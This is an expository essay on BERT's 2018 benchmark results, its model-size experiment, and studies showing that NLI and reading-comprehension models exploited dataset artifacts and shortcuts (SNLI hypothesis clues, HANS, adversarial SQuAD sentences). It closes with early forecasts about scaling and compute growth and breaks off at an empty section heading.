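Devlin and colleagues trained two models on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. BERT Base is the same size as GPT, with 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and 110 million parameters. BERT Large has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per token and 340 million parameters. Each took four days to train, Base on 16 of Google's TPU chips and Large on 64.

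| Test | Best earlier system | BERT Large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 72.8 | 80.4 | no overall figure yet |
| MultiNLI, matched (accuracy) | 82.1 | 86.7 | no figure in the paper |
| SQuAD v1.1 (F1) | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SWAG, choosing what happens next (accuracy) | 59.2 | 86.3 | 85.0 for one expert, 88.0 for five people voting |
| Named entity recognition (F1) | 92.6 | 92.8 | no figure in the paper |

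Later tables give the GLUE score as 80.5. The abstract lists the gain on MultiNLI as 5.6 points, but the paper's results table shows 4.6.

BERT's SQuAD result drew attention because its score of 93.2 was two points above the human score. It came from an ensemble of seven models that had also trained on a separate set of trivia questions; a single model with the same extra training scored 91.8. BERT was not the first system to beat the human score, since the previous leader already had 91.7. The human score also depends on who measured it, as the leaderboard listed 91.2 and Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported 86.8 in 2016. ELMo's best ensemble had still been 3.8 points below the leaderboard's human score.

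The SWAG result was more surprising. In SWAG, a system has to choose the most likely continuation of a scene, such as what a girl crossing monkey bars does next. Its creators published the dataset in August 2018 and chose the wrong answers to be hard for machines, yet BERT raised the record by 27 points within two months.

### The size experiment

Near the end of the paper, Devlin and colleagues report training six BERT models of different sizes on the same text with the same procedure. They give the models' accuracies on development data, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

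| Layers | Attention heads | Numbers per token | SST-2 | MRPC | MultiNLI | Perplexity on hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 768 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 5.84 |
| 6 | 3 | 768 | 90.7 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 5.24 |
| 6 | 12 | 768 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 | 4.68 |
| 12 (Base) | 12 | 768 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 3.99 |
| 12 | 16 | 1,024 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 3.54 |
| 24 (Large) | 16 | 1,024 | 93.7 | 87.8 | 86.6 | 3.23 |

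Each row of the table has lower perplexity and higher scores on all three tasks than the row above it. Large made about 14% fewer errors than Base on MultiNLI, 8% fewer on MRPC and 11% fewer on SST-2. Doubling pretraining from 500,000 to a million steps also raised Base's MultiNLI score by almost a point.

In their comment, Devlin and colleagues wrote that people had known for years that bigger models do better on large tasks such as translation. They believed they were the first to show that "extreme model sizes" also bring large gains on tasks with very little labelled data, given enough pretraining. MRPC has only 3,600 labelled examples, and by the usual rule of thumb a network with 340 million parameters should have memorized them. Devlin and colleagues found it "perhaps surprising" that models already large by the standards of the time kept improving.

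This was much better evidence for the scale claim than OpenAI had offered in June. It also bears on the ELMo team's doubt that lower perplexity would make a model more useful for other tasks, since perplexity and task scores improved together in every row. But the evidence is still narrow. It covers three GLUE tasks, although the text mentions four, and the largest model is only about three times the size of Base. Some gains, such as the 0.2 points on MRPC, are small enough to be noise, and the paper doesn't report the spread across the five runs.

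### Why it was an ablation

The paper's main argument is that two-way pretraining was "the single most important new contribution". BERT Large was also bigger than GPT, which could have explained its higher scores, but BERT Base was the same size as GPT and still beat it. On the eight GLUE tasks that the team averaged, GPT scored 75.2, Base 79.6 and Large 81.9, so about two-thirds of the gain came without any increase in size, though Base did have more text than GPT and larger training batches. In a paper about a new pretraining method, size was a rival explanation to rule out, and the conclusion doesn't mention the ablation on model size, an experiment that changes one part of a system to see how much it contributes.

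The field's habits probably mattered as well. In *BERT*, a Stanford talk on 17 January, Devlin (2019) asked why pretraining of this kind had not been popular earlier. He answered that good results needed 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. He imagined a team in 2013 whose sentiment classifier reached 80% accuracy after eight hours of training, and 80.5% with a further week of pretraining. He suggested that reviewers would have asked who would do so much computing for so small a gain.

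By then Devlin, BERT's lead developer, had changed his view of what mattered most. On his closing slide, a month before GPT-2, he wrote that BERT's biggest impact on the field was that with pretraining, "bigger == better, without clear limits (so far)". This was the plainest statement of the scale claim so far, though his examples were all language tasks. He noted that improvements had not levelled off, which he thought was good for people building language systems but not necessarily for researchers, since it was unclear whether adding clever parts on top of BERT helped much. In a later lecture, *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, he reported that improvements "(unfortunately)" seemed to come mostly from more expensive models and more data.

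Few readers in 2018 took the size table as the main news, and Google had not encouraged them to. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018), which announced the release of the code on 2 November, opened with the shortage of labelled training data, which is part of the reuse claim. When Ruder recommended the Stanford slides in his newsletter, he mentioned new results such as the effect of the masking strategy.

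### What the press reported

On 19 November 2018, The New York Times ran an article by Cade Metz on the new models, which Pulse reprinted as *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*. The article quotes seven experts and opens with a SWAG question about a woman who sits down at a piano. Metz wrote that BERT answered such questions "just as well as humans did", which is fair, since its score fell between the two human scores.

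| Expert | View in the article | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Howard, fast.ai | Near-human language tools can automate or assist work in law and medicine | Reuse |
| Sam Bowman, New York University | The models are a step toward "still-faraway goals", such as software that summarizes messy information | Reuse, with a longer horizon |
| Sebastian Ruder | A "wake-up call" for researchers who thought the field had hit a ceiling | Reuse, and perhaps scale |
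| Jacob Devlin, Google | Old ideas began to work because modern hardware handles far more data | Scale, looking back |
| Jeff Dean, head of AI at Google | BERT is "not all that big in terms of where we want to go" | Scale |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | The systems are a long way from understanding prose, and fast progress may not last | Doubts the scale claim |
| Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI | "Explosive progress", but machines remain far from human common sense | Reuse; doubts general capability |

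Dean made the strongest forecast, that ever larger amounts of computing power would produce machines that handle language better. He could pay for the experiment, and he also had an interest in the result because Google had designed its own chips for training neural networks. Marcus objected that researchers tend to pick tasks on which they can make progress. That is a reasonable complaint about the size experiment, which tested three tasks from a benchmark built to reward transfer, but it is no reason to expect larger models to stop improving on those tasks.

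Nobody in the article predicted that larger models would lead to human-level ability. The most ambitious prospect Metz himself described was a machine that can "finally" carry on a decent conversation, and the main danger he described was more convincing bots on social media. Picciano (2018), who copied the article to his blog at the City University of New York that day, introduced it as "Another small but important step for A.I.!"

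### The race past the human baseline

GLUE's designers did not expect systems to catch up with people so soon. Bowman, one of them, thought in late 2017 that computers still weren't very good at understanding writing, and he wanted a test that would measure how well they did, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019). After BERT, his group needed to know how much room for improvement was left on GLUE.

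For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) paid online workers to do all nine tasks. Each worker saw brief instructions and 20 practice examples. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and the majority answer counted. The last column of the table gives the scores of a BERT Large model that the team fine-tuned on no more than 500 labelled examples.

| GLUE task | People | BERT Large | BERT Large, 500 examples |
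|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 37.2 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 88.1 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 80.8 | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 80.4 | 89.3 | 75.4 |
| MNLI, matched | 92.0 | 86.7 | 61.8 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 85.7 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 61.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| GLUE average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 68.5 |

People were ahead on six tasks, by more than 20 points on the two with the least training data. BERT's lead on QQP, the Quora questions, probably came from the task's 364,000 training examples. Nangia and Bowman could not work out simple instructions that matched the dataset's labels, so their workers had to guess what counted as a duplicate. On items where all five workers agreed, people's overall lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. The last column also limits the reuse claim, because although pretraining reduced the need for labelled examples,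 BERT with 500 of them was still far behind people who had seen 20.

On 20 March 2019 a Stanford system built on BERT took the lead with 83.2, as Jack Clark reported in his newsletter Import AI. By 24 May a version of BERT that Microsoft had fine-tuned on several tasks together had scored 83.9, and in June Microsoft's system passed the human score, according to *Natural Language Processing Models Get Literate*. In early July XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, had a score of 88.4.

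Much of the final gain in the nine-task average came from WNLI, a small pronoun dataset. For a year, no system beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the most common answer. Then several teams generated extra training examples by rule and reached 90.4%. That jump raised the average by 2.8 points, more than twice the 1.3 points by which XLNet beat the human score.

Bowman's group had already built a replacement for GLUE. For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked the field for proposals, received about 30 and kept tasks that were too hard for current systems but manageable for most college-educated English speakers. SuperGLUE has eight tasks, including two from GLUE (RTE and a new version of the pronoun test), and some require reading a whole paragraph. In one example, Susan invites five friends to a party. One of them is sick, but all five come, and the system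 has to infer that the sick friend recovered.

Wang and colleagues attributed the progress on GLUE to "ever-increasing model capacity, compute power, and data quantity", along with better network designs, but they expected significant progress on SuperGLUE to require substantive innovations in machine learning. Julian Michael, one of the benchmark's developers, later told Quanta Magazine that the race had become "a scaling game". *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) described SuperGLUE as one of the benchmarks that systems had saturated. It also called the human baselines unreliable, in part because some of them came from five workers voting on only 100 test items.

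## Tests showing that models exploited flaws in datasets

The record scores of 2018 are evidence of language ability only if answering the test items requires that ability. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018), published seven months before BERT, showed that a simple program could answer two-thirds of the SNLI items by reading only one of the two sentences in each.

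In SNLI, the photo caption is called the premise, and the sentence a worker wrote for it is called the hypothesis. The team trained fastText, a classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. Without the caption, the classifier had nothing to compare the hypothesis with, so it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3%. It scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched half of the test and 52.3% on the mismatched half, against about 35% for the most common label. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. Samuel Bowman, who had led the creation of SNLI, was a co-author.

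### Clues in the hypotheses

The clues came from the way crowd workers wrote the sentences. One worker wrote three sentences about the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For the sentence that follows from the caption, the worker wrote that there are at least three people on a loading dock, which dropped the sexes and made the number vaguer. The neutral sentence added a purpose, that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction added "not" by claiming that she is not taking money for any of her sticks. Someone who knew these habits could label all three sentences without the caption.

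Such habits let workers write a valid sentence quickly, and SNLI's instructions probably encouraged some of them. The sample answers for a caption about two running dogs mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". "Outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most strongly linked to the "follows" label.

Gururangan and colleagues measured these links with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

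PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a word occurs 300 times, 240 of them in contradictions and 30 under each of the other two labels (invented figures). If the three labels are equally common, you would expect 100 of the 300 to be in contradictions by chance, so the ratio is 2.4 and the PMI is log 2.4, or about 0.88. An unrelated word has a PMI of 0.

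This measure can be misleading for rare words. A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, has a ratio of 3, although that could easily be a coincidence. The team therefore added 100 to every count, which lowers the rare word's ratio to about 1.02 but the common word's only to 1.7.

The words most closely tied to contradictions included "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also included "sleeping", because it contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. Neutral sentences tended to add details the premise doesn't give, with words such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite". Even the strongest clues were fairly rare, so the classifier had to combine many of them. For example, "because" appeared in only 4.1% of MultiNLI's neutral sentences. Sentence length also helped the classifier. Half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses had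 nine words or more, while 60% of those that follow from the caption had seven or fewer.

The team then tested how much full NLI systems, which read both sentences, depended on these clues. They called an item "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis and "hard" otherwise, and measured the accuracy of three strong systems on each group. The table gives the results for the best one, DIIN.

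| Test set | All items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

About 67% of the SNLI items are easy, and they account for roughly 63 of DIIN's 86.5 points. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated the success of NLI systems and that the task "remains a hard open problem". That is fair, but DIIN also got 72.7% of the hard items right. Those are the items fastText got wrong, so DIIN must have learned a good deal from comparing the two sentences, even though its overall score exaggerated how much.

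Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across the labels. Deleting the easy items would not have repaired the dataset, because if a team removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would then signal one of the other two labels. Some easy items also test a real inference, such as that a dog is an animal.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently found the same problem in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They trained a recurrent network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of them and did no better on the other four. The largest relative gains came on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, and MultiNLI. People had written the hypotheses in both datasets from scratch. On a dataset about the roles people and things play in an event, the network reached 86.6%, above the best published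 result of 80.6%.

Poliak and colleagues noted that a hypothesis can give away its label because of a writer's habit or because it is plainly true. For example, a dataset of science questions includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". A system that relies on such knowledge isn't doing the task as instructed, but its answers do reflect some knowledge of the world.

The problem also affected one of GPT's most impressive results, its record on the story-ending test ROCStories. Both teams cited 2017 work by Schwartz and colleagues, who had set an earlier record there with a simple classifier that used only the writing style of the endings. OpenAI took GPT's score as a sign of reasoning over several sentences, but the score is much weaker evidence of that if a system can gain points from the style of the endings.

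### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

Jia and Liang had already found a different weakness in reading comprehension systems. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they added one misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph and left the question and its answer unchanged.

A program wrote each sentence in three steps. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it first replaced key words with similar or opposite ones, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then chose a false answer of the same type as the true one, here "Central Park". Finally, it combined these into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers fixed the grammar and discarded any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. A careful reader can ignore the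 added sentence because the question is about ABC.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems, using for each question whichever of up to five added sentences hurt the system most. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because someone is likely to make a mistake in at least one of five attempts. When Jia and Liang added a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2. In another test, on four systems, a program searched for the ten words that hurt the system most, whether or not they were grammatical, and the average F1 fell to 6.7.

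The systems had mostly learned to look for a passage that resembles the question. That usually works on SQuAD, because an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph rarely has two sentences that nearly match the question. This is more a gap in what the data tests than a mistake in the data, unlike the clues in SNLI. All sixteen systems predate ELMo, GPT and BERT, so their failures can't show whether pretraining had solved the problem.

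### BERT's three shortcuts

Four months after BERT appeared, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested it on NLI. They suspected that systems trained on MultiNLI would learn to answer "follows" whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. They built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three versions of this shortcut, generating 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for only half of the pairs. Systems only have to decide whether the hypothesis follows, so guessing scores 50%.

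The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of BERT Base after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

| Shortcut: assume that a premise implies... | Pair for which it fails | BERT, shortcut right | BERT, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
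| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, but it labeled the second sentence as following from the first in almost every HANS pair. When the two sentences differed only in that the subject and object were swapped, it was wrong every time. Three older systems did worse than BERT on most of the pairs, but BERT still scored far below chance.

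Training on MultiNLI did little to discourage this shortcut. In the training examples where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, the hypothesis follows in 2,158 and doesn't follow in only 261. A system that always predicts that the hypothesis follows is therefore right on about 89% of these pairs. Many of the 261 exceptions have "not" or a similar word in the premise, so a system can handle them with a separate rule about negation.

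McCoy and colleagues doubted that BERT lacked the necessary grammar, because Yoav Goldberg had found that it matched verbs to their subjects well, which requires telling subjects from objects. They therefore added 30,000 new pairs, built from the HANS templates, to MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples. After this training, BERT scored 100%, to the nearest percent, on each of the six parts of HANS.

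To check whether BERT had only memorized the templates, the team left some of them out of the training data, with mixed results. BERT scored 84% and 96% on the two withheld templates with adverbs such as "probably" and "certainly". It scored 0% on withheld pairs with a passive premise and a hypothesis that follows from it, presumably because it had learned from the remaining passive examples that such hypotheses never follow. The extra training also helped on another group's test of comparisons between animals. Accuracy on the pairs that break the shortcut rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

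Crowd workers also found HANS hard, scoring 76% even after the team excluded the 105 of 200 who failed simple attention checks, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so they weren't using the shortcuts.

### A near-human score that fell to chance

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a result that had surprised them on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. In this task, a system receives a claim and a reason for it, and chooses which of two further statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, and undermines it if they all do. Working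 this out requires some knowledge of search engines and monopolies.

BERT Large's best score in 20 training runs was 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Its median score was 71.2%, and it failed to learn anything in five runs. The dataset has only 1,210 training examples, which seemed far too few to teach the knowledge needed.

Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a clue to the correct answer. In 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contained it, and that statement was correct 61% of the time. Other common words, such as "is" and "are", were weaker clues. When they trained BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim or reason, its best run reached 71%, six points below its best run on the full items. They explained the gap by adding the best-run gains from including the reason (four points) and the claim (two points). This sum is shaky because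 it compares only the best of 20 runs in each setup, and the average scores fell when they added either one.

Their second test is much more convincing. They copied each item and reversed the claim. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", for example, the reason stays the same but the other statement is now correct. Every statement is then right once and wrong once, so its words alone give no clue to the answer. On this balanced test, BERT averaged 50%, the same as guessing, and its best run scored 53%.

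Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension" but was "a very strong learner", since it had found subtler clues than simpler systems had. Both descriptions fit the classifiers they trained. The balanced test doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better examples, because they had trained it on the original data, which still contained the clues. When they also trained it on reversed claims, it beat chance, though they attributed this to other clues that linked claims to statements.

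### Three conclusions people drew

A reader could take these failures to mean that the benchmark is flawed, that the tested model doesn't understand language, or that models of this kind will never lead to understanding. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

The evidence is strongest for the flaws in the benchmarks. Two groups working separately got about the same score on SNLI using only half of each item, and this result doesn't depend on how one defines "understanding". It also explains why a small gain in a headline score could be hard to interpret. But a flawed benchmark can still be informative. BERT beat the older systems on MultiNLI and also on most of HANS, which McCoy and colleagues had built so that the shortcuts would not help.

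The classifier that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MultiNLI didn't use the difference between paying and being paid, so it did not understand those sentences in any useful sense. But the pretrained network underneath it contained information about subjects and objects, and with about 8% more training data the same network got the HANS items right. The tests therefore show much more about the effects of fine-tuning on a particular dataset than about what the network had learned from books and Wikipedia.

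The tests give almost no support to the claim that such models can never lead to understanding. Each team tested finished systems, and none varied model size or the amount of pretraining text to see whether the failures persisted. Only a trend across many models could show that the failures persist, and the teams had only a few months of results on BERT.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument for an absolute limit, which doesn't depend on these tests. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), a paper on how researchers report failures, called this argument sound under some definitions of meaning, but pointed out that it can't be used to predict how well a system will do a task. A translation program might build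 a detailed internal model of the world from text alone and use it for every sentence, yet still lack meaning in this sense. The argument also doesn't justify strong predictions about systems that learn from images as well as text.

### Bowman's reply and the later results

Bowman's main complaint was that researchers kept citing old failures as if they applied to new systems. His central example was Jia and Liang's test. The table combines the scores he collected with Jia and Liang's results for people.

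| System | Year | SQuAD (F1) | With the most harmful added sentence | With one random added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| People | 2017 | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

In two years, the gap between the best system and people on the hardest version of Jia and Liang's test shrank from about 40 points to about 11. Pretraining had removed much of the weakness, though a single added sentence still lowered even XLNet's score by 20 points. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, a co-author of HANS, cited Jia and Liang's 2017 results as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

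Bowman found a milder form of the same problem in studies of pretrained models. He looked at ten papers from the analysis track of a leading 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. By then, newer models sometimes performed very differently. On SuperGLUE's pronoun test, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, a 2020 successor, scored 96%.

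He also objected to quoting raw scores on tests built to defeat a particular system. Anyone can make a test on which an imperfect system scores zero by collecting its mistakes. He proposed that researchers who report a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was meant to trick it. By this rule, McCoy and colleagues reported their HANS results fairly. They named the model, which was one of the best of its time, and said plainly that they had designed the test around its likely errors.

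Bowman did not deny that companies and the press exaggerated, but he thought underrating the systems was dangerous too. He argued that people who see a system working well won't trust a researcher who tells them it understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researcher's warnings about bias. He also argued that a field that underrates its systems will prepare badly for more capable ones. His argument is more persuasive because he had helped to expose the clues in his own dataset.

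Later work only partly supports the view that larger models stop relying on the shortcuts. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison in which RoBERTa and the much larger GPT-3 did about equally well on HANS. The paper's own experiments tested whether language models follow grammar or word order. The researchers gave each model eight examples of turning a statement into a question. All eight fit two rules: move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first.

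The researchers then gave the models sentences for which the rules produce different questions, such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". The correct question begins "Haven't my zebras", but a model that moves the first auxiliary begins with "Have". Most of the models learned to handle sentences like the examples, but their results on the new kind varied widely. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters and extra training on computer code, did much better than Llama 2 with 70 billion. The researchers concluded that the pretraining text and later training mattered more than size.

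Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found a clearer effect of scale. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and three models from the French company Mistral on five NLI datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS. The models did poorly without examples but much better with a few in the prompt. The larger models in each family were clearly more accurate on every dataset except one, where scores had levelled off. The three Llama models were trained on the same amount of text, so their gain came from size rather than more training data. Madaan and colleagues also found that any leakage of test items into the training text made virtually no difference to the scores.

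Even the largest model stayed below 70% on one of the five, Adversarial NLI. People wrote its items to fool existing systems, so Bowman's warning about raw scores applies. The trend across models is more informative than the scores themselves, and the larger models did far better than BERT.

### Artifacts since 2024

Some of MultiNLI's official labels are also open to dispute. When Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MultiNLI items that the largest Llama model was marked wrong on, every one was open to interpretation. In one, the speaker thought that working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The official label is neutral, but 66 of the 100 people who labelled the pair agreed with the model that the hypothesis follows. On a sample of such items, the majority of 100 people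 disagreed with the official label 32% of the time. The sample was harder than average, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably lower. Still, a system that scores close to the top of MultiNLI may be losing points for reasonable answers.

Researchers are also still trying to stop models from learning the clues. One method, product-of-experts training, starts with a deliberately limited model, such as the hypothesis-only classifier in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). During training, the method multiplies the limited model's probability for each label by the main model's. If the word "nobody" leads the limited model to give "contradicts" a probability of 0.9, learning the same clue would do little to improve the combined prediction. The main model therefore learns more from pairs that the clue isn't enough to label. At test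 time, the main model makes predictions alone.

Changes to training have reduced BERT's reliance on shortcuts but not removed it. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, with ordinary training, still gets only 10%, 1% and 5% of the HANS pairs right when the three shortcuts give the wrong answer. Of the methods that left its other answers intact, the best was a variant of product-of-experts training, which raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%. Its overall score was 65%, where guessing gives 50%, and the results varied a lot between training runs. Seven years after HANS appeared, researchers are still finding the same fault in BERT, which is useful for testing remedies but gives little information about newer systems.

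Language models now write some datasets themselves, but this hasn't removed the habits of hurried crowd workers. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested hypotheses that GPT-4 and other models had written for NLI items. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with fastText. It correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's test items and 88% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 had apparently used the same giveaways as the crowd workers, and more consistently. It may have learned them from SNLI or arrived independently at the same quick ways of writing a contradiction.

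Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' sentences seem to share patterns. A system trained on one model's text and tested on another's could therefore get a high score for the same reason that fastText did in 2018.

Some newer datasets come with a hypothesis-only check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 77 to 88 for two versions of Google's Gemma model when they see both sentences, and 21 to 29 when they see only the hypothesis. The second range is below the 33.3 expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset has no simple artifacts. That may be too confident, because the team seems to have prompted general-purpose models that had not been trained on this dataset and so could not have learned its writing habits. A model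 that sees no premise might also sensibly answer "neutral" most of the time, and always answering "neutral" would score only about 17 if the F1 is averaged over the three labels. A stricter check would train a classifier on SEA-NLI's own hypotheses.

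## Who said that scaling language models might lead to general AI

The tests of 2018 and 2019 did not show how well a much larger model would perform, but a few people had already made forecasts. Most predicted only that larger models would perform better. A smaller number expected neural networks to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Hardly any of them named language models as the route to AGI before February 2019.

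### A formula for the gains from more data

In December 2017, a month before the ULMFiT paper, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how a network's errors fall as its training data grows. They worked at the Chinese search company Baidu and used roughly 50 years' worth of graphics-processor time. In translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, they took strong existing designs and trained them on random samples of the data, each about twice as large as the one before. At each step they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on held-out data. The results in all four fields fitted a power law:

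error(m) = α · m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant that depends on the problem and the design, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. For language models that predict whole words, β was about −0.0656, so doubling the data reduces the error by less than 5% (2^−0.0656 ≈ 0.956). Halving the error would take nearly 40,000 times as much data, compared with about ten times as much in speech recognition, where β was about −0.30.

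A better design lowered α but did not change the exponent β. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent on the same text. The best network size also grew with the data, and ten times the text needed about five times the parameters.

Hestness and colleagues wrote that in "many real world contexts" a larger dataset and model are "likely to predictably improve the model's accuracy", so companies could estimate in advance what an improvement would cost. They also expected that error would eventually reach a floor that more data cannot lower, for example because some of the labels are wrong, although they had not reached that floor on any real application. Their claim about scale was based on measurements, and they applied it to products and computer chips but did not extend it to general AI.

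A reader interested in language could easily have found the paper discouraging, because language models had the flattest curves and Hestness and colleagues warned that they "will require significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". The team did not test whether a small fall in prediction error might bring a large gain in what a model can do.

### The growth in computing power

On 16 May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, credits the analysis to Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. Its *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, published a day later, quoted the doubling time as 3.5 months, so OpenAI must have corrected the figure afterwards.

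OpenAI explained the growth in compute mainly by researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It wrote that "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance", but limited this to "many current domains" and admitted that massive computing sometimes only exposes the faults of existing algorithms. It expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

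OpenAI's May 2018 post "AI and Compute" comes close to a claim about general capability when it recommends preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities". It does not mention AGI or single out language models. The largest training run it lists is for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, at an estimated 1,860 petaflop/s-days. The large language systems in its worked examples are translation programs. The original transformer appears in an appendix on results that needed little computing, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a tenth of the figure OpenAI reported for GPT the following month.

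In July Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, worked out how long anyone could afford the trend. Computing per experiment was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If r is that interval, the time left is

years left = r · log₁₀(most anyone would spend / current cost)

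Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. He could imagine the US government spending at most $200 billion, which is 1% of national income and about the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. That is 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, so the trend could last five or six years. A company able to spend $20 billion could keep up with the trend for about four years. Specialized chips that cut prices a thousandfold might add three or four years. He gave an overall range of 3.5 to 10 years and stressed that this was an upper limit.

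Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". Carey called this prediction bold because he estimated that private companies would have dropped out by then.

He then asked which milestones the trend would reach before it stopped. One was the computing needed to simulate a human brain for the eighteen years of childhood. At a middling estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second for the brain, this comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would pass within 3.5 years. At the lowest published estimates it comes to only 200, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, and at the highest it was more than the trend would reach.

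Carey thus gave a timeline for reaching human-level ability through scale, but it depended on large conditions. The machine would need a learning method as efficient as a person's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data. He thought AGI might come before or after his milestones, and he suggested a cruder check, which was to ask whether AGI is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero is to the image network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Anyone who thinks the remaining gap is larger should expect AGI to be more than six years away. His examples come from brains and board games, and pretraining on text plays no part in his argument.

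### What Sutskever said in 2018

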